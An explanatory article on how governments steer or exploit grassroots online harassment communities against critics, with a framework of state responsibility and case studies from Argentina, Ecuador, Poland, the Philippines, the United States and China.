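# State influence operations built on grassroots harassment communities

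## What is a state operation built on a harassment community?

Governments have long silenced critics with censorship, prosecution and violence, and since the early 2010s some have also used online abuse. The people who write that abuse often do not work for the state. They are party supporters, nationalists or habitual trolls who were already attacking people for their own reasons. A government can point them at a target, give them material, spread their posts or shield them from punishment without writing any of the abuse itself.

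A 2025 campaign in Argentina had most of these elements. In 2023, Julia Mengolini, who founded the radio station Futurock, said on television that Javier Milei, then running for president, was in love with his sister and lived with eight dogs. After Milei won, his supporters responded by falsely claiming that Mengolini had an incestuous relationship with her brother. According to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, trolls target Argentine journalist with smear campaign*, they circulated a forged legal notice and AI-made sexual images, and Milei reposted some of their messages. In the Committee to Protect Journalists' interview *Argentinian journalist waiting to fight President Milei in court after deepfake pornography*, Mengolini said she had counted 93 posts by the president about her in one weekend. She also said that a congresswoman from Milei's party was among the first to share an AI-made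 video, and that the presidency's director of audiovisual production shared it too. PEN International's *Julia MENGOLINI* also reports defamatory statements in the media and death threats against her family.

Julia Mengolini's criminal complaint about the harassment names President Javier Milei and more than 20 people close to him, and alleges that public money paid for the network. A prosecutor charged Milei in August 2025, according to MercoPress' *Argentine prosecutor charges President Javier Milei over threats and defamation against journalist* (2025), though Mengolini later told CPJ that no judge had yet taken up the complaint. Those a judge has indicted are three libertarian activists, for threats serious enough to frighten her and affect her work, according to El Ciudadano's *Procesaron a tres militantes libertarios por amenazas contra la periodista Julia Mengolini* (2026). In Argentina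 Reports' *Javier Milei sues Argentine journalists for libel and slander*, Mengolini says the same trolls were bullying her before Milei became president. Blaming only the government or only angry users is therefore too simple.

### The terms

Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, complain that "disinformation", "information operations" and "influence operations" are often used interchangeably, though they may have distinct meanings. Here an *influence operation* is an organised effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, often with its sponsor hidden. A *harassment community* is a group of real people who repeatedly attack chosen targets online for their own reasons, whether or not a state takes any interest. Many of these communities have no connection to a government, and many influence operations don't involve harassment.

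Four tactics recur. *Brigading* is coordinated mass commenting or posting to harass or silence someone. *Doxxing* is publishing someone's private details so that others can find, threaten or punish them. During the 2011 uprising in Bahrain, an account called Hareghum posted photographs of protesters with their names, addresses and phone numbers, and a commission of inquiry found that people the account had named avoided sleeping at home. *Mass reporting* is filing many false complaints so that a platform removes or restricts an account. For example, trolls may flag a genuine account as fake, and the platform suspends it until the owner proves their identity. *Amplification* is making other people's posts more visible, for example by reposting them. It matters for assigning blame because the amplifier can truthfully say that somebody else wrote the words.

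A *troll farm*, by contrast, is an office where paid staff write the posts, usually under invented identities. The best-known is the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian company whose staff posed as Americans on social media in the 2010s. Supervisors handed out lists of topics and employees worked through them in shifts, though they could invent their own personas and improvise. If the sponsor withdrew, a troll farm would close, whereas a harassment community would carry on, perhaps with smaller audiences and other targets.

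Real cases often mix grassroots participation with central direction. The "IT cell" of India's ruling party, the BJP, combines volunteers with paid amateurs, sets them a daily messaging task and keeps a list of journalists to attack. Turkey's government has trained about six thousand volunteer "social media representatives". People in such groups may believe what they post, but an organisation recruited them and tells them what to do, so even the unpaid ones are closer to troll farm workers than their lack of a salary suggests.

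### Organisers and willing crowds

*Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (Starbird, Arif and Wilson, 2019) argues that members of the crowd often help carry out influence operations, and that some of them don't know an operation exists. The paper disputes the view that these operations are something bots and paid trolls do to a crowd.

Researchers who compared three campaigns call the IRA's work in American politics *orchestrated* because managers ran it from an office. Even so, it depended on communities that other people had built. The IRA first posted about Black Lives Matter roughly 18 months after that movement began. On the right, its accounts attached themselves to an existing network of conservative activists and reposted one influential member more than 1,140 times.

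Researchers call the campaign against the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group in rebel-held Syria, *cultivated*. Most of the accounts hostile to the group appeared to belong to sincere activists, while Russian state media interviewed and promoted the most prominent writers among them. These accounts outnumbered the group's supporters on Twitter by about 40% and produced about three times as much content. In a typical attack, someone quoted a post that praised the White Helmets and tagged allies, who then replied, mocked and reposted. The targets experienced this as brigading, but there was no order behind it. Newcomers learned the routine by watching, so nobody had to write "let's all attack this person".

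They call their remaining case, conspiracy theorising after mass shootings, *emergent*. Believers started each new round unprompted, and Russian and Iranian outlets then helped keep the theories going.

Starbird and colleagues worked mainly from public posts, and they say that coordination could have taken place in private messages and that some apparent activists could be paid agents. "Cultivated" therefore means that the researchers saw state support and little sign of command, though command may have existed.

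### Six tasks in an attack

If several parties share the work, it helps to list the work. Nimmo and Hutchins do something similar with a ten-step "kill chain", which follows an operator from acquiring accounts onwards so that investigators can find the earliest point at which to break the chain. But they built their model to track a threat actor's observable steps, and they exclude organic social movements from it. An attack that runs partly on volunteers needs a list that leaves open who performs each step. Six tasks cover most cases:

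1. choosing the target
2. making the material, such as the rumour, the image or the hashtag
3. spreading it
4. posting the abuse
5. protecting the attackers from punishment
6. hiding the sponsor

| Task | Troll farm | Co-opted community |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Managers, on the sponsor's behalf | An official or friendly commentator, or the members themselves |
| Making the material | Paid staff | Members and partisan media; sometimes the state, with leaked or private data |
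| Spreading it | Staff accounts and bots, plus real users they fool | Officials, partisan media, members and sometimes bots |
| Posting the abuse | Paid staff under false names | Members, for their own reasons |
| Protecting the attackers | The employer and the state behind it | Officials who praise or reward them, or decline to prosecute |
| Hiding the sponsor | Staff, through invented identities | Often nobody, since the attackers are real people with real opinions |

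The right-hand column describes a tendency, and some cases depart from it. In the Mengolini campaign, for example, President Milei openly spread the posts from his own accounts. Whether the government also organised or paid for the rest of the campaign is still disputed.

### Four degrees of state responsibility

The list of tasks separates the kinds of work involved. For deciding blame, the scheme to start from is in *State-Sponsored Trolling* (2018), by the human rights lawyer Carly Nyst and the online propaganda researcher Nick Monaco, who from late 2015 spent more than eighteen months studying cases in seven countries. They define state-sponsored trolling as governments' use of targeted online hate and harassment to intimidate and silence critics, which covers both troll farms and volunteers. Drawing on the Atlantic Council's work on cyberattacks, they argue that policy makers should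 care less about who carried out an attack than about who is to blame for it, and they describe four ways in which a state can be to blame. They give examples of each category but no formal tests, though asking one question per category separates most of their cases.

A campaign is *state-executed* if the attackers belong to a body that the state set up, funds or commands, whether or not they are paid. For example, Azerbaijan's government founded and financed the youth group Ireli, whose volunteers posted in bulk partly because they hoped for government jobs.

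An operation is *state-directed or coordinated* if the attackers are outside the state but receive specific instructions from it. Evidence of this includes a named target, a hashtag or a text to post, sent through a channel the government controls or under a contract it signed. In Venezuela, the communications ministry ran Telegram channels that sent supporters hashtags and memes, and one pro-government channel told its subscribers to attack the head of the country's largest food company with a hashtag blaming him for shortages.

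An attack is *state-incited or fuelled* if an official, or someone who plainly speaks for the government, singled out the target before the attack took off but did not instruct anyone to take part. For example, after a Turkish court sentenced the journalist Ceyda Karan to two years in prison in 2016, Karan posted a sarcastic tweet about it. Seventeen minutes later, a well-known pro-government commentator declared the sentence too short. The abuse that followed lasted nearly three days and totalled 13,723 tweets from 5,800 accounts.

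An attack is *state-leveraged or endorsed* if it would have happened anyway and the government then made use of it, by citing the abuse as public opinion, rewarding the attackers or letting them know they would not be punished. China did this when it cited online anger at a French journalist as grounds for refusing to renew her visa. If the government did none of these things, the attack is ordinary harassment, even if officials were pleased by it.

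The authors say that their categories often overlap. They classify the IRA, formally a private company, as state-executed, but a private firm that won an Ecuadorian government contract to run a troll centre as state-directed. People receiving hashtags in Venezuela would also have struggled to tell direction from incitement. The authors call it direction when the ministry pushed a hashtag through its Telegram channels, but incitement when Diosdado Cabello, a former vice president with a show on state television, used the show and its Telegram channel to push one against an opposition politician.

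Turkey is a harder case. In 2013 the mayor of Ankara attacked the BBC reporter Selin Girit in seventeen tweets and asked followers to make a hashtag trend, and within hours it had appeared in more than 35,000 tweets. In 2016 Karan's attackers followed a commentator, and no office-holder called for the attack. Later that year an account with 3,500 followers started a campaign of nearly a week against the television journalist Nevşin Mengü, and better-known government supporters joined in afterwards. Nyst and Monaco read this sequence as the state refining its methods until it no longer needed to give the signal. They may be right, and they have evidence of a wider system, including leaked recordings of a presidential adviser discussing trolling. But the same sequence could occur if government supporters had simply learned to act alone, and a theory in which less visible involvement counts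 as greater sophistication is hard to disprove. For the Mengü attack itself, state endorsement is the easier charge to defend.

In the Argentine case, Milei's reposts look like incitement if they came before most of the abuse and like endorsement if they came after. If a court found that public funds paid for the network, the case would move up to direction or execution.

### Why use people you do not employ?

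Existing harassers are cheap. They bring their own accounts, followers and enthusiasm, and many will work for status or the chance of a post.

Grassroots participants are more believable than officials. Starbird and colleagues recall a network of neighbourhood volunteers who spread propaganda in Nazi Germany. People knew that party members had to say the right things, so the same message carried more weight from a shopkeeper or a teacher. Hundreds of apparently spontaneous strangers are also more frightening to a target of harassment than one government department. Real accounts cause trouble for platforms too, because rules on coordinated inauthentic behaviour (Meta's term for networks that rely on fake accounts to mislead people) were not written for sincere users.

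Working through such a community can also give a government deniability. A journalist quoted by Nyst and Monaco pointed out that even when members of Nashi, a pro-Kremlin youth group, claimed credit for an attack, they remained one level removed from the Russian government. Not every government cares about deniability. Rafael Correa, when president of Ecuador, publicly promised 10,000 tweets in reply to each critical one, and Venezuela's communications minister announced the birth of a "Digital Militia". Rulers like these may want their support to be public so that critics know what to expect.

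A sponsor that relies on volunteers has less control over the operation. Volunteers choose some of their own targets, take a message in directions the sponsor did not plan, and do not stop on request. They can also end up in court under their own names. The three users indicted in Argentina may not leave the country or approach Mengolini, and the judge froze almost 50 million pesos of each user's assets, according to Izaguirre's *Procesaron a tres tuiteros por amenazar a la periodista Julia Mengolini*. A president cannot dismiss a follower who goes too far, as a troll farm's manager can dismiss an employee, and has to rely on hints, rewards and example.

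## How does a government steer harassers it does not employ?

Officials who cannot give harassers orders can signal whom the government dislikes, reward people who join in, and supply documents that harassers could not have found themselves. They can also leave harassers alone and use whatever they produce. These methods leave very different evidence. A president who names a critic on television does so on the record, whereas a deputy minister who passes on a judge's personal file hopes nobody will find out.

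### Naming the target

Rafael Correa, Ecuador's president from 2007 to 2017, named targets on his weekly television programme, *Enlace Ciudadano* ("Citizen Link"). In early 2015 he used it against Crudo Ecuador, an anonymous satirist whose memes had mocked him. According to Nyst and Monaco, Correa asked citizens to find out who the satirist was, so that everyone could see whether he was still funny once they knew his name. He said this was a job for the public as well as the government, because "each of you can defend the truth". In another address that year he said that if his critics on social media numbered a thousand, his side numbered a hundred thousand.

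An anonymous account called @elpatriotaec then published the satirist's phone number, identity number and home address, the names of his parents, and photographs apparently taken by someone following him. He turned out to be a thirty-year-old named Gabriel González. He received death threats online and offline, shut down his pages and left the president a message that said "You won."

Correa's part in this is clear, since he made the appeal in a national broadcast. It is much less clear who ran @elpatriotaec. The account posted password-protected documents that only González's lawyer and the Ecuadorian Intellectual Property Institute could open, which points to a leak from the institute. But hackers could also have taken the documents from the lawyer's files. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that investigates digital spying, found González among the targets of PackRat, a hacking campaign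 that pursued activists, politicians and journalists in South America from 2008 to 2015. Citizen Lab never identified the hackers but thought they were most likely backed by a government.

The attack on the investigative journalist Martha Roldós a year earlier ran in a different order, because a state newspaper chose the target and supplied the material before President Correa spoke about it. On 6 January 2014 *El Telégrafo* published emails that hackers had stolen from her. They concerned possible funding from the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation, and the paper presented them as proof that she was in effect a CIA agent. The same day, users began threatening her with rape and death and accusing her of complicity in the deaths of her own parents, one of them a former president who died in a plane crash in 1981. State radio and television repeated the paper's claims.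 A week later, Correa congratulated the newspaper in his weekly address.

Some of the people who attacked Roldós may have been paid. Contracts between Ecuadorian officials and private companies, leaked in 2016, included proposals to spread propaganda from fake accounts and attack named critics. BloombergQuint's country-by-country guide to state trolling credits Roldós with helping to show that Correa's government had built and funded a secret troll operation. Nyst and Monaco do not separate hired accounts from sincere supporters in either of these attacks, and Correa's televised appeals would have reached both groups. They say they could not always get data on campaigns from before their research began.

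During Bahrain's 2011 uprising, the account Hareghum doxxed protesters and asked other users to name the people in its photographs. It also allegedly advertised an interior ministry hotline for reporting protesters, which would have let users pass those names straight to the police. Bahrain had fewer than 1.4 million citizens, so a photograph had a good chance of reaching someone who knew the person in it.

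The main record is the report of the Bahrain Independent Commission of Inquiry, which investigated the events of 2011. The commission concluded that the account Hareghum had openly harassed, threatened and defamed people, put some of them in immediate danger, and broken Bahraini and international law. The government never acted on this finding. Other accounts copied the method and targeted prominent activists such as Maryam Al-Khawaja.

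BloombergQuint calls Hareghum "government-backed" and cites the study by Nyst and Monaco, but in their passage on the account they name no operator and report the hotline only as an allegation. The evidence better supports the narrower charge that the authorities left alone an account working in their favour after an official inquiry told them it was breaking the law.

Officials can also name a target in private. In April 2018 Tina Urso helped organise a small protest in London against Malta's sale of passports to foreigners, timed for a visit by the Maltese prime minister. By the next morning her Facebook page was full of threats and sexual insults, including a false claim that she ran an escort service. Attackers eventually published her parents' address and her national identity card number. Researchers concluded that the attackers had coordinated in private Facebook groups administered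 by government employees and officials of the ruling Labour Party, BloombergQuint reports. This suggests state direction but doesn't establish it, because a civil servant who runs a party's Facebook group may be acting as a party member. The identity number would be better evidence of state involvement if anyone had shown where it came from.

### Rewarding people who join in

Rodrigo Duterte ran for president of the Philippines in 2016 with the help of about 500 online volunteers, whom Nyst and Monaco call a cyber militia. After he won, several of his best-known online supporters received government positions. Mocha Uson, a blogger and actress, became assistant communications secretary. R. J. Nieto, who ran the pro-Duterte site Thinking Pinoy, became a consultant to the foreign affairs department. Duterte also gave bloggers who were active in harassment campaigns accreditation to cover his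 trips.

The president's communications office later formalised this favour in an interim policy. Any adult Filipino with at least 5,000 followers on any platform could get press credentials for Duterte's events, provided they published news about his activities. As Nyst and Monaco describe it, the policy set no standard of accuracy. In February 2018 Duterte barred Rappler, a news site that had investigated his online supporters, from covering events at the palace. The two decisions showed bloggers which kind of work the government preferred.

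Meanwhile, harassers attacked Duterte's critics. At the height of the attacks, Rappler and its founder, Maria Ressa, received an average of ninety hate messages an hour. Users also posted #ArrestLeiladeLima against a senator who had challenged the killings in Duterte's war on drugs, and the authorities arrested her in 2017. Others posted #ArrestMariaRessa, and Ressa was later arrested too.

At his first press conference as president-elect, Duterte said that corrupt journalists deserved to be killed, but nothing on record shows him ordering the attacks on Ressa. The nearest thing to an admission came from General Edward Año, the head of the armed forces, who publicly apologised to her because serving soldiers had spread false stories about her and joined in the abuse. Some of the attackers were therefore state employees, though the apology implies that they were misbehaving and not following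 orders. Duterte has also admitted paying trolls during his campaign, which shows how he built his following but doesn't show state spending, because he was still a candidate.

The appointments of Uson and Nieto are public, but the reasons for them are unclear. Presidents often give jobs to people who campaigned for them, and both brought loyalty and large audiences that any politician would value. The public record shows that harassment did not disqualify them, but proving that the government was rewarding it would require evidence that it counted in their favour. Whatever Duterte's reasons were, other bloggers could still infer that harassment might help them get ahead.

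Smaller rewards can work too. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, followed at least twenty-six known troll accounts on Twitter and hosted a reception that many of the people behind them attended. A politician can follow an account with almost no effort, and the user learns that somebody important is reading.

In Venezuela, the government could use food as a reward. As part of its plan for a digital militia, it set up kiosks in town squares to help people open social media accounts. The Venezuelan researcher Marianne Diaz told BloombergQuint that the committees running these kiosks also decided who received food coupons. Malnutrition was widespread, so this kind of reward was hard to distinguish from a threat.

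### Supplying the material

Poland has the most detailed record of officials feeding information to an online harasser. After the Law and Justice party (PiS) came to power in 2015, its justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, pushed through changes to the courts that many judges opposed. In August 2019 the news site Onet reported that his deputy, Łukasz Piebiak, had encouraged an online hate campaign against those judges. Piebiak resigned on 20 August, saying he did so in the government's interest and would sue Onet for libel (Associated Press, 2019).

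The harasser was Emilia Szmydt, who posted on Twitter as "Little Emi". She held no office, but through her husband Tomasz, a judge who worked at the justice ministry, she had access to sensitive information about other judges. She was also in touch with Piebiak and several judges who supported the government. Onet published screenshots from a WhatsApp group that, according to Rule of Law's *Why did the Polish deputy minister of justice resign?*, included around ten pro-government judges. They had ironically named it "Kasta" (caste), a term of abuse for the judicial elite.

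One target, Marta Kożuchowska-Warywoda, had spoken from a stage at a demonstration near parliament. In an account published by the International Association of Judges (2019), she recalls that her photograph became the lead story in the newspaper *Gazeta Polska*, Little Emi's tweets about her began to spread immediately, and public television mentioned the story in its on-screen ticker. This was her first wave of online hate. The attack depended on one very active user, a friendly newspaper and state television, and was much smaller than the mass campaigns in Ecuador or the Philippines.

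Szmydt got thanks as well as information. VSquare reported that she received a statuette of a golden hussar, with an inscription telling Little Emi that she had done the right thing and a dedication "from the Kingpin and his soldiers". It also quotes a message in which Piebiak thanked her for "undertaking activities that were both unique and extensive".

In the second half of 2018 Szmydt fell out with her husband and with one of the judges, and in 2019 she decided to expose the operation. By then another Twitter account, KastaWatch, was attacking the same judges. That year the International Association of Judges described KastaWatch as an informal group of users that included Szmydt. But journalists from OKO.press and the broadcaster TVN24 later reported that someone created the account in November 2018, around the time Szmydt was withdrawing, on a computer with an IP address belonging to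 the justice ministry. Their findings appear in English in Rule of Law's *Hater Scandal* (2024).

The account also published pages from the ministry's "green folders", its personal files on judges. Few people had access to these files, and the journalists' information suggests that Piebiak opened them most often. Metadata indicates that the photographs were taken in a park near the ministry. Amnesty International had noted a similar suspicion about one anonymous account based only on its posts, which contained classified or semi-classified material, including a confidential letter in April 2019.

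If the IP evidence is correct, KastaWatch looked like a grassroots account but started inside a ministry. The evidence does not identify who ran the account or show that a superior approved it, and in June 2024 prosecutors were still trying to establish who was behind it.

The same investigation uncovered emails about Waldemar Żurek, a judge in Kraków and one of the government's best-known critics. On 8 July 2019 a disciplinary official for judges drew up a list of possible cases against him, in an email whose subject line called him a hog. The list included Żurek's critical statements to the media and the sale of an old tractor. A colleague forwarded it to Piebiak, who sent it on to Ziobro's private address four minutes later. Later that month Piebiak proposed "heating up the media on Żurek" to a ministry media adviser. The adviser replied that they needed more information to avoid making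 Żurek look like a martyr, and suggested focusing on his allowances and the tax on the tractor.

These emails are strong evidence that officials picked a target and planned how to discredit him. They are weaker evidence about the harassers, because the plan was to place stories in the media and Szmydt had already left. Ziobro has denied knowing about the smear campaign. The forwarded email shows that Piebiak wanted Ziobro to have the list, but not that Ziobro read or asked for it.

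Prosecutors filed no charges while PiS was in power. Ziobro was also prosecutor general, and the independent judges' association Iustitia said at the time that he could not be objective about the case, according to iNFOnews. After PiS lost power, prosecutors in Wrocław took over the main investigation in March 2024. They have about 200,000 emails, mostly from Piebiak's private account, and have identified about fifty judges as victims. A notice from the regional prosecutor's office (Prokuratura Regionalna we Wrocławiu, *Aktualności Prokuratury Regionalnej*, 2025) shows that by February 2025 prosecutors had asked a court for permission to prosecute somebody in the affair, and that the court had excluded a judge from hearing the request.

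Szmydt, who had exposed the affair, was the first person to stand trial. In 2025 a court in the town of Bochni found her guilty over her posts about Żurek. The verdict was not final, and her lawyer told Radio Kraków that they would probably appeal because the court had reasoned that nobody but her could have written the posts. He had also argued at trial, Radio Kraków reported, that the court only had to decide whether she had defamed or insulted Żurek, and that the wider affair was a matter for Wrocław. He was right about that, so even a final verdict would not prove the case against Piebiak. Żurek asked the state to put the organisers on trial.

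Szmydt's former husband, Tomasz Szmydt, and Arkadiusz Cichocki, both judges, confirmed details of her account of official involvement to journalists in 2022, then testified to a committee that the opposition had set up in parliament. But Tomasz Szmydt fled to Belarus in 2024, and Polish authorities now want him on allegations of espionage, according to Associated Press' *Poland lifts immunity of a judge who defected to Belarus*. A defence lawyer could use this to attack his credibility. Piebiak continues to fight the allegations and has brought a private prosecution against an opposition MP who called him the head of a set-up looking for dirt on judges, according to Rule of Law's *‘This is intimidation of the opposition’*. In July 2025 Żurek became both justice minister and prosecutor general, so Piebiak's defenders can now raise the objection that judges once raised against Ziobro.

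Brazil's Federal Police have described a similar arrangement, in which a group inside the national intelligence agency, Abin, compiled dossiers on opponents while Jair Bolsonaro was president and pro-government influencers published the contents. In June 2025 the police recommended charges against more than thirty people. These are investigators' conclusions, and prominent suspects deny them. If the police are right, the dossiers came from an agency that can collect much more information than a deputy minister can.

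### Using what harassers produce

A government can also get information from harassers. Canary Mission is an anonymously run website that profiles students, academics and others whom it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews, mostly on North American campuses. In March 2025 the Trump administration began arresting noncitizen students and academics who had taken part in pro-Palestinian activism, aiming to deport them. The American Association of University Professors and other plaintiffs sued, and the trial that July revealed that officials had found some of the names through Canary Mission.

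The key witness was Peter Hatch, who runs the intelligence office of Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of the US immigration enforcement agency ICE. Judge William Young's *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (2025) recounts his testimony. In early March 2025 Hatch's superiors told him to review the more than 5,000 people listed on Canary Mission's site. He could not remember who gave the instruction, and he had not known of the site before that month. The job was too big for any normal unit, so he assembled a "tiger team" with analysts who usually worked on terrorism, counterintelligence, cybercrime and trade. The team wrote reports on individuals, and another division used these to write to the State Department, which decided whether to act.

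Young found that Canary Mission supplied most of the names. The American Association of University Professors' *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact and Requested Rulings of Law* (2025), a filing by one side that cites the transcript line by line, puts the share at 75% or more, based on Hatch's testimony. Other names came from the pro-Israel group Betar and from lists that Hatch's superiors gave him, some apparently originating with Tom Homan, the president's "border czar".

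Hatch's analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5% of the roughly 5,000 people on Canary Mission's list. According to Hatch's description, cited by the American Association of University Professors, they skipped US citizens, people who were neither students nor academics, anyone they could not identify, and anyone who had not attended a protest. None of these steps tested whether Canary Mission's accusations were true, so the low percentage does not show that the analysts vetted the list carefully. Hatch also testified that his analysts look for indicators of support for terrorism and leave it to others to judge whether the support was real. His office ordinarily starts work when an agent with an open investigation asks for help, but in this case it started with a website's list of names.

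Canary Mission's material sometimes went into the file along with the name. The report on Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident who had helped lead the protests at Columbia University, listed no criminal history but included a Canary Mission article that described him as a lead negotiator for an anti-Israel student coalition. The next day a senior official signed a letter asking the State Department to consider whether he could be deported. This does not show that Canary Mission caused Khalil's arrest, since he was already well known and the report also cited news articles and social media posts.

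Hatch told the court that Canary Mission "is not part of the US government", TRT World reported, and The Independent (2025) quoted him as saying that leads had come from many websites. Canary Mission said it had had no contact with this administration or the previous one. Both statements could be true, because anyone can read a public website without contacting its owner. ICE's earlier assurance that it did not rely on Canary Mission's lists is much harder to reconcile with Hatch's testimony.

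The government's main defence was Secretary of State Marco Rubio's argument that the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952 allows him to deport noncitizens whose presence could have serious adverse consequences for foreign policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*. Judge Young rejected this defence on 30 September 2025 and ruled that officials had set out to chill protected speech. He made no finding on whether Canary Mission's profiles were accurate, and admitted a page from its site only to show that officials had treated it as a primary source.

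In January 2026 the judge declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. The appeals court then suspended the part of his order that would have let members of the plaintiff associations quickly challenge changes to their immigration status. The Knight Institute, which brought the case for the plaintiffs, lists the appeal on its page *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* as fully briefed and awaiting a date for oral argument.

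The state was using a private blacklist. Whether this was also an influence operation depends on how broadly one defines the term, but there is a reasonable argument that it was. Young found an organised and intentional effort to discourage people from speaking, and according to the Knight Institute, some noncitizen academics stayed away from protests and withdrew from conferences. That changed the public debate, as officials wanted.

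But it makes more sense to call this repression that used a harassment community's research than an influence operation. The officials acted openly, arresting people under a policy they had announced, so they did not need to deceive the public about who was speaking or make a campaign look spontaneous. If these arrests counted as an influence operation, so would every imprisonment of a journalist, and the term would stop being useful. The case still helps explain how governments and harassers work together, because a private website with no public accountability in effect chose most of the people federal analysts would look at. Its contributors also now know that a name on the site may end up in an immigration file, which gives them a reason to add more.

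### Where the cases fall on the four degrees

Based on the evidence for each case, the table places it on the scale from state-executed, through directed and incited, to endorsed or leveraged.

| Case | Degree | Weakest link in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ecuador: Crudo Ecuador | Incited | Who ran the account that published his details, and how it got the locked documents |
| Ecuador: Martha Roldós | Incited by a state newspaper; possibly directed | How many of the attackers the government was paying |
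| Bahrain: Hareghum | Endorsed, through inaction | Who ran the account |
| Malta: Tina Urso | Directed, if the group administrators acted for the government | Whether they acted as officials or as party members |
| Philippines: pro-Duterte bloggers | Endorsed | Whether harassment helped them get their posts |
| Poland: Little Emi | Directed | Whether Piebiak gave her instructions or only help and thanks |
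| Poland: KastaWatch | Executed, if ministry staff ran it | Who was using the ministry's connection |
| Brazil: Abin dossiers | Directed, on the police account | Whether the influencers took instructions or were simply glad of the material |
| United States: Canary Mission | Leveraged | Whether any official encouraged the site, of which there is no evidence |

Rewards don't fit the scale neatly. Giving a blogger a government job endorses the blogger's past attacks, but it can also incite new ones by people who want a similar job. The American case is also hard to place on the scale. Nyst and Monaco had in mind governments that cite online abuse as public opinion, as China did with the French journalist, whereas US officials used the website to find people.

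In Ecuador, Bahrain and Poland, the weakest part of the evidence in each case concerns an anonymous account that seemed to have official help. Investigators have technical evidence of where the account began only for KastaWatch, the Polish one. That evidence came to light because Szmydt turned against her contacts and PiS then lost an election. Polish prosecutors are now examining why nobody brought charges earlier, when the evidence was already strong.

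## How does the Chinese state work with nationalist volunteers?

Researchers who study the online mobs that attack critics of the Chinese Communist Party rely on what the attackers posted, what censors removed and what the victims concluded. Nobody has published records like the emails and ministry IP address that Polish investigators had. The available evidence is enough to show that officials and volunteers help each other, but rarely who started an attack or whether anybody gave an order.

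### The campaign against Vicky Xu

*China's Propaganda Against Foreign Media Increases* (Huang, 2021) reports that Vicky Xiuzhong Xu was once a party loyalist and trained in Beijing as an English-language broadcaster. She left China and began reporting on human rights. In March 2020 she and her co-authors at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, published *Uyghurs for Sale*. They estimated that labour transfer schemes had sent at least 80,000 Uyghurs from Xinjiang to factories elsewhere in China between 2017 and 2019. They wrote that the conditions strongly suggested forced labour and that the factories supplied at least 82 well-known brands.

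The main attack on Xu came a year later, during a boycott over cotton. In August 2020 the Better Cotton Initiative, a non-profit group whose members include Nike and H&M, had announced that it was suspending its work in Xinjiang. State propaganda waited roughly six months before calling for a boycott of these brands in late March 2021 (Fang, *Wangbao (Cyberbullying) and Jubao (Reporting)*, 2024). By the end of the month a hashtag supporting Xinjiang cotton had more than four billion views on Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter (The Diplomat, *Xinjiang Cotton and the Shift in China's Censorship Approach*, 2021), and people were posting videos of burning Nike shoes.

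In early April, media outlets and influencers began to blame Xu for the brands' decisions, although her report was about manufacturing, not cotton. They called her a "race traitor" and a "female demon". Her name trended for days on Weibo and on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and more than eight million Weibo users clicked on her name and on stories shaming her. Users wanted someone to track down her family and make them apologise for raising her, according to ANI's *Scholars, researchers face abuse, sanctions by China*. Freedom House's *CCP Hand Behind China's Xinjiang Cotton Backlash* also reports that she received death threats and that friends of hers in China were briefly detained.

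State newspapers joined the attacks on Xu, but more carefully. On 3 April *China Daily* only hinted at "very unorthodox moral behavior" in its own text, but it printed a screenshot of a video that slandered Xu by claiming she was sleeping with more than ten men. A *China Daily* editorial also called the doxxing of Xu "in no way undeserved", according to a Washington Post passage that the blog Hot Air reprinted in *The 'banshee' threatened and harassed by China for telling the truth* (2021). A week later Global Times' *'Bewitched' Vicky Xu who fabricates Xinjiang story stokes anti-China sentiment in Australia* (2021) attacked her again and quoted a professor who described the online anger as a "spontaneous overflow of powerful feelings".

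Meanwhile, censors hid her work. China Digital Times' *CDT Weekly, April 2-9* reported that a Weibo search for Xu's name together with "Nike" or "Uyghur" returned nothing, even though both words often appeared in the results for her name alone. Users could easily find posts calling her a traitor but would have struggled to find out what she had written.

Xu, a professional propaganda analyst, called this "clearly a coordinated attack". She may be right, but the public evidence isn't enough to confirm it. After two weeks of official anger about cotton, a nationalist blogger would not have needed instructions to look for a Chinese person to blame. The selective censorship and reported detentions are better evidence of state involvement because volunteers can't do either, but they show only that the authorities took part, not that they started the attack.

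### Wangbao and jubao

Fang, a media scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, studied 25 campaigns against critics of the Chinese authorities between January 2019 and December 2022, using news articles and prominent social media posts. In 2022 Fang also interviewed 13 victims of such campaigns and surveyed 52 journalists and content creators who had experienced politically motivated online harassment.

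*Wangbao*, literally "online violence", is the Chinese term for mobbing somebody on the internet. *Jubao* means reporting somebody to a platform or the authorities, through channels provided by the platforms and the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Victims of one usually experience the other too. People who are reported can lose their accounts or jobs, or be invited "to tea", a euphemism for interrogation by state security police.

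Six of the 13 interviewees said that users had reported them en masse. They had seen posts recruiting people to report them or received notices from the platform. The person who reported an ordinary citizen was usually someone they knew, such as a colleague or an old classmate, and some of these acquaintances went to a nationalist influencer instead of the regulator. Jubao (reporting) can therefore lead to punishment for private remarks that strangers would never have heard.

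Many Chinese users learned jubao (reporting) for non-political reasons. Pop fans, for example, report fans of rival stars, using the language of official regulations to make their complaints more likely to succeed. The state does not have to choose targets or recruit anyone, because it runs a complaints office and users decide whom to report.

### Who takes part, and what they earn

Fang's interviewees placed the participants on a spectrum from most to least official. At the official end are central party media such as *People's Daily* and Xinhua. Their content probably reflects policy, but they seldom join smear campaigns. Their websites and social media accounts join in more often, as does the Communist Youth League, which sometimes acts on its own initiative. Next come *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid that belongs to *People's Daily*, and its spin-off account Bu Yidao, which frequently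 targets liberals. Local officials also run accounts and mostly choose the content themselves. Guancha, a commercial nationalist website, is closer to the private end, which includes influencers and small accounts with no state connection.

The role of *Global Times* is the hardest to determine. Some observers read its articles as the will of the leadership, while two interviewees who knew the system well said that the editors choose many of the targets themselves, because attacks attract attention that the paper can turn into money. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a given article came from a directive or from an editor's sense of what will sell.

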